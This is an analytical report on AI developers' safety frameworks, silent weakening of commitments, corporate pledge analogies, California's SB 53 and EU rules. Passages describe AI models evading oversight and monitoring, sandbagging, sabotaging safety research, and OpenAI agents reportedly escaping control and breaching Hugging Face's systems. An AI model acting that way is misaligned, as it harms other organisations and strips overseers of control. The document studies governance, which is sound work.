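Anthropic's move to version 3.0 involved 86 material changes, of which 28 were announced, 31 partly announced and 27 unannounced. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is 67 percent. The lenient rate, which counts only the fully unannounced ones, is 31 percent. Across the eight pairs for which the developer published an account of its revisions, there were 392 material changes, with a strict rate of 64 percent and a lenient rate of 30 percent. The other four pairs are all from xAI, which published no such account. Counting its 88 changes as unannounced would raise the rates to about 71 and 43 percent.

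On the strict standard, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings, and weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight pairs. For example, Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research had given a doubling of the rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration. The company removed the number in a revision and, when announcing it, described the capability levels as "sharpened". OpenAI committed in 2023 to keep enabling outside research and government access. The second version of its framework left this to the company's discretion, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentioned the change.

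Zhu does not conclude that companies hid these changes deliberately. The people who write announcements may prefer to describe what they have added. Either way, anyone who follows a framework through its announcements will think it stronger than it is.

The rates depend on how finely the coder divides the text. If a company announces only in general terms that it has loosened its testing rules, a coder who counts three separate rules will record three changes that were not fully announced. When Zhu counted by section instead of by commitment, the strict rate fell to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent.

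These figures also depend on the coders, most of which were language models. A Claude model made the first pass using Zhu's written rules. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 decisions individually and accepted the rest after a spot-check of 45 led to one correction. Claude models later repeated the coding, and Zhu re-examined the rows where they disagreed with the earlier decisions. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty. Their codes for whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent matched Zhu's final codes too rarely to meet the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were over the line between announced and partly announced, which affects only the strict rate, so the 30 percent figure is the more reliable of the two.

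No other person coded the documents independently, and Zhu designed the rules and settled the disputes. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is also one of the companies studied. Zhu has released the documents and the coding, so independent human coders could check the results.

### What the frameworks leave out

Zhu's study measures changes in what companies have written, while Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks as written at one point in time. Any record of kept promises should be read with their low scores in mind, because a vague enough commitment is hard to break. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" without a measurable condition.

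The gap between typical and best practice was widest in governance, which includes who makes decisions and who audits them. The median company scored 20 percent, while a company that copied the best existing practice on each governance criterion would have scored 75 percent. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and more than half scored zero on having a dedicated risk executive.

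Neither study shows what the companies did in practice. A company can weaken the wording of its commitments but keep its safeguards, as Anthropic did in 2026, or it can keep the wording and not follow it.

### Evidence about conduct

The most direct evidence comes from cases where a model reached the point that was supposed to trigger stronger safeguards. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes three such cases, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported applying stronger protections because they could not rule out a biological weapons risk. This is a good record, but it comes from the companies' own reports and cannot include cases where a company wrongly decided its model was below the threshold.

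*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is a broader attempt to check companies' conduct. It breaks the eight commitments companies made from 2023 onwards into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored each of the 16 companies, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the scores and settled the rest by discussing them with colleagues.

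The average company satisfied 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 percent. Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, scored lowest at 13 percent. A company may have scored low because it disclosed little. Other scores are too generous. For example, fourteen companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio, but several of them made no models that produce either.

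Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the commitment closest to the safety levels discussed in earlier sections. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in its abstract and 22.9 percent in its results. The individual scores match the 17 percent figure, since three companies satisfied two of the three indicators, two satisfied one, and eleven satisfied none, for 8 of 48 possible points. Only Anthropic had disclosed a programme for insider risks. By contrast, all 16 companies had reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models.

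The White House commitments had no completion date, and nobody was responsible for monitoring them. The researchers also could not tell whether a company had changed its behaviour because of its promise or was already doing what it promised. A company that had red-teamed its models for years (paid people to attack them in search of flaws) would get the same credit as one that started after signing.

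### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they set a deadline of February 2025 for publishing a safety framework. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog organisation, graded the sixteen original signatories after the deadline and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) divides those ten into four that had partly complied and six that had fallen short. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F.

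These grades depend on both whether a company published something and whether it was good enough. The Midas Project listed Meta and xAI among the companies that fell short, although both had published a document (xAI's was a draft). In its framework, Meta promised some security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable". A stricter or looser reader could therefore move several companies from one group to another.

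Counting published documents avoids this problem. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list that appears to be from early 2025, includes published frameworks for eleven of the twenty companies that had signed by then. Seven had published nothing, and IBM and Samsung had published documents of a different kind. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the total had risen to twelve by December 2025, with Nvidia the only addition. Most of the late companies had therefore still not published a framework ten months after the deadline.

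The deadline probably caused some companies to act. Bengio and colleagues report that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve, which supports the idea that a public deadline can prompt action. But companies only had to write a document to meet it, which is far easier than building a safeguard, and eight of the twenty had still not written one by the end of the year.

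### Emissions targets that came due in 2020

AI companies' promises are too recent to provide much evidence about distant deadlines. Companies have set greenhouse gas emissions targets for much longer, and many of those targets ended in 2020. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) traced what happened to the 2020 targets at 1,041 firms, using the firms' reports to CDP, an organisation that collects climate data from companies. The study included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 percent of either a firm's direct emissions or the emissions from the energy it bought.

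By the end, 633 firms (61 percent) reported meeting their target and 88 (8 percent) reported missing it. The other 320 (31 percent) stopped mentioning the target without reporting an outcome. For example, Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that Finnair's 2020 target was missing from its financial statements when that year arrived, and that two new targets, for 2025 and 2045, had replaced it.

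Firms whose targets disappeared cut their emissions, on average, about as much as firms that reported success, and some may have replaced their targets with more ambitious ones. But 63 percent of those with targets for total emissions would have missed them. If the same share applied to all 320 firms, about 200 more firms missed their targets than admitted it, and the true failure rate would be about 28 percent, more than three times the reported rate.

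Jiang and colleagues found that firms faced hardly any consequences for missing a target. They found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms that failed, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure. News organisations covered three of the failures. The researchers found no significant fall in share prices, no increase in critical shareholder proposals and, with one exception among the less ambitious targets, no loss of environmental ratings. However, announcing the same targets years earlier had brought firms better ratings and more favourable media coverage.

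All three firms that the media covered had acknowledged the failure themselves. In the days around the articles, the market value of two of them, FedEx and Kraft Heinz, fell about 4 and 6 percent below what the researchers would have expected. Two cases are too few to establish that the articles caused the losses. But if they did, investors punished firms for admitting a failure but not for saying nothing. Of the four options in the earlier model, letting a target disappear seems to have cost these firms the least.

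Firms that received more media coverage about emissions met their targets more often and were less likely to let them disappear. Firms in countries that required environmental disclosure did worse on both counts. The researchers suggest that these firms may be under more pressure not to report a failure, though firms elsewhere may also have overstated their success. The firms reported all of these outcomes themselves.

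### Promising to set a target

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) has a system closer to Anthropic's old promise to define ASL-4. A company can publicly commit to setting an emissions target before it has worked one out. It then has 24 months to submit a target, which SBTi checks against its standards. Until January 2023, when a company missed the deadline, SBTi quietly deleted it from its public list. Since then, SBTi has kept such companies on the list with the label "commitment removed". According to S&P Global, the change followed criticism that SBTi was not holding companies accountable.

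The new rule had its largest visible effect in March 2024, when SBTi withdrew recognition from 239 net-zero commitments, all from one campaign. A company reaches net zero when removals from the atmosphere balance its remaining emissions. Bloomberg's *CO2 Watchdog Delists Net Zero Pledges of More Than 200 Companies* reports that 590 companies had made such pledges, so about 40 percent missed the deadline.

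SBTi's *Final campaign evaluation report published, including commitments removed* (2024) gives a much better figure for the same campaign, reporting that 84 percent of 971 companies set a science-based target. The figure is better mainly because a company could count as a success by setting a near-term target, as about 60 percent of the 239 had done. The 84 percent also includes companies whose targets SBTi was still checking, according to edie's *Hundreds of businesses drop net-zero commitments due to Scope 3 challenges*. The campaign's success rate therefore depends on which promise we count.

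Around half of the companies that answered SBTi's survey said emissions from their suppliers and customers had been an obstacle to setting a net-zero target. Like Anthropic with its higher safety levels, these companies had promised something that depended partly on others, and they found the nearer goal more manageable.

Trellis' *After their net-zero pledges expired, most companies set a course without SBTi* found in 2025 that SBTi had since approved net-zero targets for only 17 of the 239 companies. Some of the others had turned to different schemes. Unilever, for instance, still planned to reach net zero by 2039 but used another definition of the term. The public label did not put off new participants, since submissions of net-zero targets more than doubled in 2024.

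The threat of being publicly labelled may have led a few companies to withdraw their commitments early. In November 2022, SBTi announced that it would label removed commitments, and it gave companies until the end of January to withdraw without a label. Kaspereit (2025), in *A Dynamic, Survivorship Bias-Free View on Science-Based Targets*, reconstructed the list of commitments from archived copies of SBTi's website. The number of companies whose near-term commitments had been deleted without a label rose from 68 to 79 when that period ended. By September 2024, SBTi had labelled 333 near-term and 296 long-term commitments as removed. Most companies that were going to miss the deadline for their commitments evidently did not think the label was worth avoiding, or did not expect it.

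SBTi has since changed its requirements. It had considered requiring companies to announce a net-zero commitment or ambition before it approved their targets. Beveridge & Diamond's *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard 2.0* reports that the final standard, published in 2026, instead requires approval by the company's own leadership and adds an assessment at the end of each target period. A company can still announce its goal early, but the announcement no longer has to come first.

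### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry adopted the Responsible Care programme in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the main trade association had to promise to follow codes on pollution, safety and relations with the public. The codes set continuing duties rather than a single deadline, and for more than a decade companies assessed their own compliance.

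King and Lenox found in 2000 that members had reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. In 2013, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used data from 1988 to 2001 to estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a separate study, the same two economists found that membership reduced accidents by roughly two thirds. One possible reason for the difference is that an accident is expensive for the plant and embarrassing for the whole industry, while routine pollution attracts less attention.

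The association began requiring certification by outside auditors in the 2000s. The data in these studies end before then, so they show how the programme worked when companies checked themselves, but not how much certification improved it.

### What the promises had in common

All of these promises were public, but they differed in other ways that affect how easily a company could avoid keeping them.

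| Promise | Deadline | Who checked | Consequence of falling short |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | None | Nobody at first; researchers later scored public documents | No penalty |
| Seoul commitments | February 2025 | Outside groups, on their own initiative | No penalty, but a poor grade from a watchdog |
| Emissions targets for 2020 | 2020 | Mostly the firms themselves | Almost none that researchers could detect |
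| Commitments to set a net-zero target | 24 months | SBTi | A public label |
| Responsible Care before certification | None; continuing duties | The members themselves | No explicit sanctions |

SBTi's net-zero pledges had a fixed deadline and a body that checked every company against it, but about 40 percent still failed. The checks made failures easy to count but did not prevent them, probably because companies had to do so little to get the label. The same checks on the 2020 emissions targets would have left far fewer outcomes unknown.

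### Companies that promise and companies that do not

These success rates don't measure how much a promise changed what a company did, because companies choose whether to promise. Suppose 80 of 100 careful companies would build a certain safeguard whether or not they promised it, and so would 20 of 100 careless ones. If only the careful companies promise, 80 percent of those that promised will have the safeguard, compared with 20 percent of the rest, and promising will look effective even though it had no effect.

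The first seven companies to sign the White House commitments scored 69 percent on average, while the eight that signed two months later scored 45 percent. The first group's two extra months can hardly explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to act. The researchers suspect that the first group's existing practices were already closer to what the commitments required.

Climate research has the same difficulty. Firms with 2020 targets were larger and had better environmental records than other firms that reported to CDP. The studies Kaspereit lists conflict on whether firms reduced their emissions after joining SBTi. Bolton and Kacperczyk found a small reduction, but also found that firms with lower emissions were more likely to commit. Berg and colleagues found no reduction after accounting for whether an outside party had checked a firm's emissions data. Firms with such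 checks did reduce their emissions relative to their size. This may be because checking works, or because firms that intend to improve are more willing to be checked.

Selection can also work in the opposite direction, because a company with a poor record has more to gain from a reassuring promise. Jiang and colleagues found that firms that set emissions targets later tended to have worse environmental records than those that set them earlier. They suggest that the later firms may have noticed that nobody was punished for missing a target.

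Missing records add another bias. SBTi quietly deleted companies that had not followed through, so anyone who later downloaded its list would have seen mostly companies that had. Kaspereit estimates that a researcher who relied on a single copy of the list could miss up to a quarter of the companies that belonged on it. Similarly, Zhu found nine cases in which an AI developer had changed the text of a framework file but kept the same web address or version label, so a reader who had not saved the earlier copy might never know what the developer had promised.

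Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing promises within a single company. Freiberg and colleagues, whose work Kaspereit also reviews, compared firms' science-based targets with the same firms' other targets and found that the science-based ones were harder and came with more investment in cutting emissions. A similar study could compare how quickly each AI developer builds the safeguards it has promised and those it has not. Promises would still look more effective than they are if developers mostly promise what they have already started to build, so researchers would need to know when work on each safeguard began.

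## When a published commitment becomes legally binding

Most of the promises in the previous section had no legal force, so a company that dropped one risked little beyond its reputation. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Each company, rather than the legislature, still decides what safety levels to promise.

### What California's SB 53 requires

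The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is usually called SB 53, its bill number. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), places its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. If Northmere, the invented developer, earned $400 million, it would have to report serious incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risks, but it would not need a framework, however capable its models were.

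A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

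Four other rules affect how a company makes and keeps promises:

- When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took to follow the framework.
- If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.
- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework. The ban does not cover statements that were reasonable and in good faith.
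- It faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

The good-faith exception applies only to statements, so a company that fails to follow its own framework seems to be liable even if it misread the framework in good faith.

Under the thirty-day rule, a company can change almost anything without approval, and its justification doesn't have to convince anyone. But it can no longer lawfully stay silent about a material change, as AI developers did with about 30 percent of the changes in Zhu's count. A company that rewrites the whole document might still justify the rewrite in general terms and leave readers to work out which promises are missing.

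The statute doesn't specify which version binds the company during those 30 days. Northmere might weaken a promise on Monday, release a model under the new wording on Tuesday and publish its reasons four weeks later. The attorney general could argue that the company had to follow the published framework, which was still the old one on Tuesday.

SB 53 also makes violations easier to discover. If an employee who works on serious risks has reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred and reports it to the attorney general, the developer may not punish them for doing so. Without such reports, the state would depend largely on what companies publish about themselves.

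### Why a modest promise becomes safer

A company that chooses its own legal duties has a reason to choose easy ones. Suppose Northmere is considering a promise to reach SL3, RAND's level for resisting criminal syndicates, before its next release. The promise would earn it extra trust worth $5 million, but Northmere sees a 20 percent chance of falling short. If failure would cost $10 million in embarrassment, the expected cost is $2 million, so the promise is worth making. If a public lawsuit would raise the cost of failure to $30 million, the expected cost is $6 million, and Northmere does better to write that it will "apply appropriate security measures". It might do the same security work either way, but outsiders would have no specific promise to hold it to.

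The fine would be a small part of that $30 million. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which is based on the Midas Project's monitoring, reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, a company earns $1 million in about 26 minutes, so such a fine would hardly deter it from releasing a valuable model. The fine can still discourage a bold promise, because a company can easily write a vague one instead. In the four-option model from an earlier section, the law makes breaking a promise more expensive but makes it little harder to revise the promise or declare that a threshold has not been crossed.

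A case from before the law took effect shows why a precise promise is riskier than a vague one. In August 2025, xAI published a framework promising not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a particular benchmark. According to Gallagher, it released a coding model a week later that scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a coding model. Critics could object at once because the promise contained a number, and they would have had much weaker grounds if xAI had promised only to keep dishonesty "acceptably low".

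Gallagher argues that rules companies write for themselves will converge on the weakest. Her main example is Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53 and then, shortly before the law took effect, published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. She describes the framework as having risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them, and as much thinner than the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, where the detailed promises stayed.

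OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is its framework under SB 53, while practices that go beyond the law stay in its voluntary Preparedness Framework. The legal document's top tier for cyberattacks describes almost the same abilities as the voluntary framework's Critical level, but the legal document omits the voluntary framework's promise to halt development. It contains a general rule that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it lets OpenAI decide what is acceptable.

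This is fairly good evidence for Gallagher's argument, though companies may have other reasons to keep two documents. OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal computing thresholds. The legal document is also broader in one respect, because it covers manipulation and loss of control as separate categories.

Moving voluntary promises to a separate document does not exempt all of them from the law. The ban on misleading statements covers any statement a developer makes about managing catastrophic risk, wherever it appears. SB 53 also defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, so the attorney general might argue that a detailed voluntary policy counts as one, whatever the company calls it. The company would answer that it has designated another document to satisfy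 the law.

### How far the minimum contents help

SB 53 limits vagueness a little by listing ten subjects that every framework must address. The developer has to describe how it:

- uses recognised standards and best practices;
- sets and tests capability thresholds;
- applies safeguards when a model reaches them;
- reviews those safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company;
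- uses outside assessors;
- decides when to update the framework, and when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures;
- protects unreleased model weights;
- responds to serious incidents;
- makes sure its staff follow the framework;
- manages risks from its own use of its models, including models that get around oversight.

A company that ignored weight security would therefore break the law. But the law requires it only to describe its approach to each subject, and sets no standard for how good that approach must be. Northmere could set one capability threshold so high that no model would cross it for years, because the statute provides only that thresholds "may include" several tiers. It could also describe its weight security without naming any attacker it expects to stop. On outside assessors, OpenAI's framework provides that the company "may solicit" input from external experts,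 but does not require it to.

The sixth subject gives companies influence over when their duties begin. Google promised new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, it updated a reasoning mode called Deep Think, which then scored 84.6 percent on a difficult test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. According to Gallagher, Google said the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and Google later said it had done further tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, which suggested to Gallagher that Deep Think had been running on the new model. A clearer rule for what counts as a new model would have made the dispute easier to settle.

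California could still demand more detail. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, treats the necessary level of detail as one of the choices the state makes as it starts to apply the law. If the attorney general treated an empty description as no description, companies would have to say more. But a court might disagree, and a company could still describe an undemanding rule in detail.

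Leaving the standards open is defensible. Ziosi presents SB 53 as a way for the state to gather evidence about risks before it sets fixed rules that may soon be out of date. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who considers the law's lack of prescriptions arguably a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best standards. Politics also limited legislators, and a stricter bill might have produced no duty at all. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that the strictest proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

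### The risk tiers that OpenAI did not publish

The Midas Project's main allegation against OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company has followed its own rules. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework names four categories of risk and sets three tiers of increasing danger for each except manipulation, where its approach "remains exploratory". Forlini reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI had published no tiers for a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, for GPT-5.6 itself in July, or for GPT-6 Astra in September. The models' system cards, the safety documents OpenAI publishes at release, did not mention the tiers or have sections matching the four categories.

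OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks, that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices fit specific regulations. The published reply gives no reason for the missing tiers.

OpenAI says in the framework that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept a risk, and that it publishes "details of these assessments" when it launches a model. It does not expressly promise to publish the tiers. OpenAI could argue that it assigned them internally and that the test results in its system cards were the details it had promised.

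The Midas Project has a stronger argument from the statute, which requires a summary of the results of assessments under the framework. If the result of an assessment is a tier, a summary that omits the tier leaves out the conclusion. OpenAI could respond that a summary need not contain everything and that SB 53 allows a company to put the required information in a system card. But whichever document the company uses must still include that information.

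Readers could partly work out the missing tiers for Astra from what OpenAI published under its other framework.

| Category | What the top tier describes | What readers could infer about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help | Probably the top tier, since OpenAI's Critical rating uses almost the same test |
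| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help | A rough comparison with the biology rating |
| Loss of control | Outperforms leading experts on most complex projects and can evade oversight undetected | No tier, because the other framework has no matching category |
| Harmful manipulation | No tiers | Nothing to infer |

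Loss of control is therefore the most serious omission. A model reaches the second tier if it performs broadly like a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI tested how well Astra could control its reasoning and evade monitors, and published the results. But it did not say whether those results put Astra in the second tier, so outsiders could not tell how it had applied its own standard. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, which makes the omission easier to understand, but SB 53 makes no exception for exploratory parts of a framework.

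The possible penalty is uncertain because the statute doesn't explain how to count violations. If each release counts as one violation, the three releases could bring a penalty of at most $3 million. If each missing tier counts separately, the three categories that have tiers would produce nine violations across the three releases, and the maximum would be $9 million. OpenAI might also dispute that the preview counts, since SB 53 doesn't treat a model as deployed when others are given access mainly to develop or evaluate it.

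### An earlier dispute over wording

In February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke California's new AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The coding model was OpenAI's first to reach the High level for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, explains that the Preparedness Framework required safeguards to stop such a model from misbehaving, for example by sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

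OpenAI answered that a model needed these safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report that accompanied the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for this ability and relied on approximate ones. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release.

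The last point is hard to answer because the law allows OpenAI to change its framework and explain why, so it could have added the missing condition in advance. Instead, OpenAI explained the condition in the safety report, asking readers to accept an interpretation it published only when it needed to rely on it. If a court found this interpretation wrong but reasonable, the good-faith exception might protect OpenAI's statements that it had complied, but it would not excuse a failure to apply the safeguards.

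The complaint would be harder to bring today because, since May, OpenAI has named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, and the disputed requirement is in the other document. There is no public evidence that OpenAI separated the documents for this reason.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company can adopt whatever plan it likes and change it as needed, as long as it does not violate the plan or lie about it. The dispute suggests that applying even these requirements depends on someone deciding what a plan means. The attorney general can ask a court to decide after a release, but no independent body does so beforehand.

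In February, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In August, it announced one into the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, but not into the missing tiers. California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) reports that the state demanded information from OpenAI at the end of September and was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

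### California's suit against OpenAI

The break-in also exposed a gap in SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Politico found the break-in fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. Most incidents that developers must report involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. They must also report a model that deceives them to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. A serious data theft can easily meet none of these conditions.

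OpenAI, which had opposed the bill, asked California in August to extend the law to models in training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also proposed stronger security throughout development.

California sued OpenAI on November 16 under older laws. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. A violation of another statute could in principle count as an unlawful practice, but press accounts of the suit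 describe claims about misleading statements and unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later, and has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies. No court has ruled on these claims. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replies that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

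This part of the case concerns what OpenAI said about its existing safeguards. In the first section's terms, the alleged assurances were closer to conformance claims than to targets. The state has to show only that OpenAI's description of its current practice was misleading, not that OpenAI missed a future safety level.

The nuisance claim does not depend on any promise. The state argues that unsafe testing endangers many people and that the potential harm outweighs the testing's social value. A developer with even the vaguest published framework could face the same claim, so vague wording protects a company against some lawsuits but not this kind. If the claim succeeds, developers will have a stronger reason to reduce the danger itself, whatever they have promised.

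The remedies also differ. The state seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so it would need to prove 400 violations by one defendant to reach the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53. It also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, while SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order that restricted testing could matter far more than a fine of a few million dollars.

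### Tiers under European law

The European Union has a more demanding list of contents. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety and security chapter covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must show in some other way that they meet the act's requirements. Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

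Signatories to the Code of Practice must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that no model of theirs has reached, and describe safeguards for each tier. They must also estimate when their models will pass the highest tier reached so far, and justify the estimate. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) adds that they must apply safety margins to allow for weak tests, abilities that appear later and safeguards that users might evade. They may proceed with development and deployment only if they judge the risks acceptable.

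The code requires a tier that a company's models have not yet reached, so the company has to plan for each level before it needs it and keep extending the scale. SB 53 allows a company to comply without describing any level beyond its current models. If OpenAI places Astra in the top cyber tier, for example, it would seem to need a higher one under the code. The lack of tiers for manipulation also looks hard to reconcile with the code, although OpenAI describes its published framework as a summary, and the version it gives the AI Office may contain more.

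The EU code still lets the company define the tiers and decide which risks are acceptable. It differs from SB 53 mainly in how much a regulator can see. Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it, and a report on each model before placing it on the market. At least once a year, they must review whether the framework is adequate and whether they have followed it, explain any failure and plan a correction. In its framework, OpenAI promises a remediation plan for failures under the EU code but makes no such promise for California.

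A signatory need not meet the security commitment for a model less capable than one anyone can download. This is sensible, since a thief would gain little, but it also means that a legal duty to protect a model's weights can end when another developer publishes a more capable one.

The European Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, a year after they began to apply to new models. It can request information, demand access to models and order recalls. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The recall power could make the European system much stricter than SB 53, but companies won't know how strict the system is until the Commission uses that power.

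### New York, Illinois and federal law

Other American states have followed California's approach more closely than Europe's. New York's RAISE Act also requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, as Gallagher notes, and Ziosi reports that SB 53 has inspired a similar approach in Illinois. A company that operates in all three states therefore has even more reason to write one cautious document that satisfies all of them. Similar rules in several states could also help enforcement, because one attorney general might pursue a broken promise that another ignores.

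Federal law may replace these rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing a federal duty to publish frameworks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes a different proposal, made by OpenAI in June, for a "reverse federalism" that would write the California, New York and Illinois measures into national law. Companies would still have to keep the promises they chose to make, and would still have an incentive to make modest ones.

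### Aims and statements of fact

American consumer and securities law treat a company's aims more leniently than its claims about the present. This matters for AI developers because many of their commitments combine both.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects many forward-looking statements by listed companies from investors' lawsuits. This protection applies if the company attached meaningful warnings about what might go wrong, or if the investors cannot prove that it knew the statement was false. It does not cover statements of present fact or initial public offerings. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a company's belief that its contracts were legal, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not untrue merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about its basis.

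Consumer law often reaches similar results. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, courts generally ask whether a statement is likely to deceive the public, and the state does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive. Stating an aim is usually not deceptive if the company honestly held it and failed to meet it, but making a promise with no intention of keeping it can be fraud. The table applies these rules to three of the statements Northmere considered in the first section.

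| Northmere's statement | In its framework under SB 53 | Under laws on misleading statements |
|---|---|---|
| "We aim to reach SL3 by the end of next year." | Hard to breach while it makes a real effort | Misleading if it has no such aim, or hides facts that make the aim unrealistic |
| "We will not release a stronger model without SL3." | A release below SL3 breaches it, even after an honest mistake | Misleading if it never intended to keep the promise |
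| "We meet SL3 now." | Unlawful if materially false, unless the claim was reasonable and in good faith | Misleading if the claim is false and important to readers |

The second column shows why a lawyer would prefer the word "aim" in a framework. The third shows that the word can also help readers, because a company that calls a level an aim is not claiming to have a safeguard it lacks. SB 53 would discourage ambition less if companies could publish bold aims alongside firm but more modest duties, as Anthropic does with its nonbinding roadmap. The risk is that companies would turn every important promise into an aim, leaving the attorney general with nothing to enforce.

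Calling a target an aim still leaves some legal risk, because it implies that the company is working toward it. Suppose Northmere announces in January that it aims to reach SL3 by December, moves its security engineers to a product launch in March, and repeats the announcement to customers in April. Had Northmere worked seriously all year and still missed the target, it could say that the work was harder than expected. The April announcement would be much harder to defend, because by then Northmere had stopped the work that customers would assume was under way.

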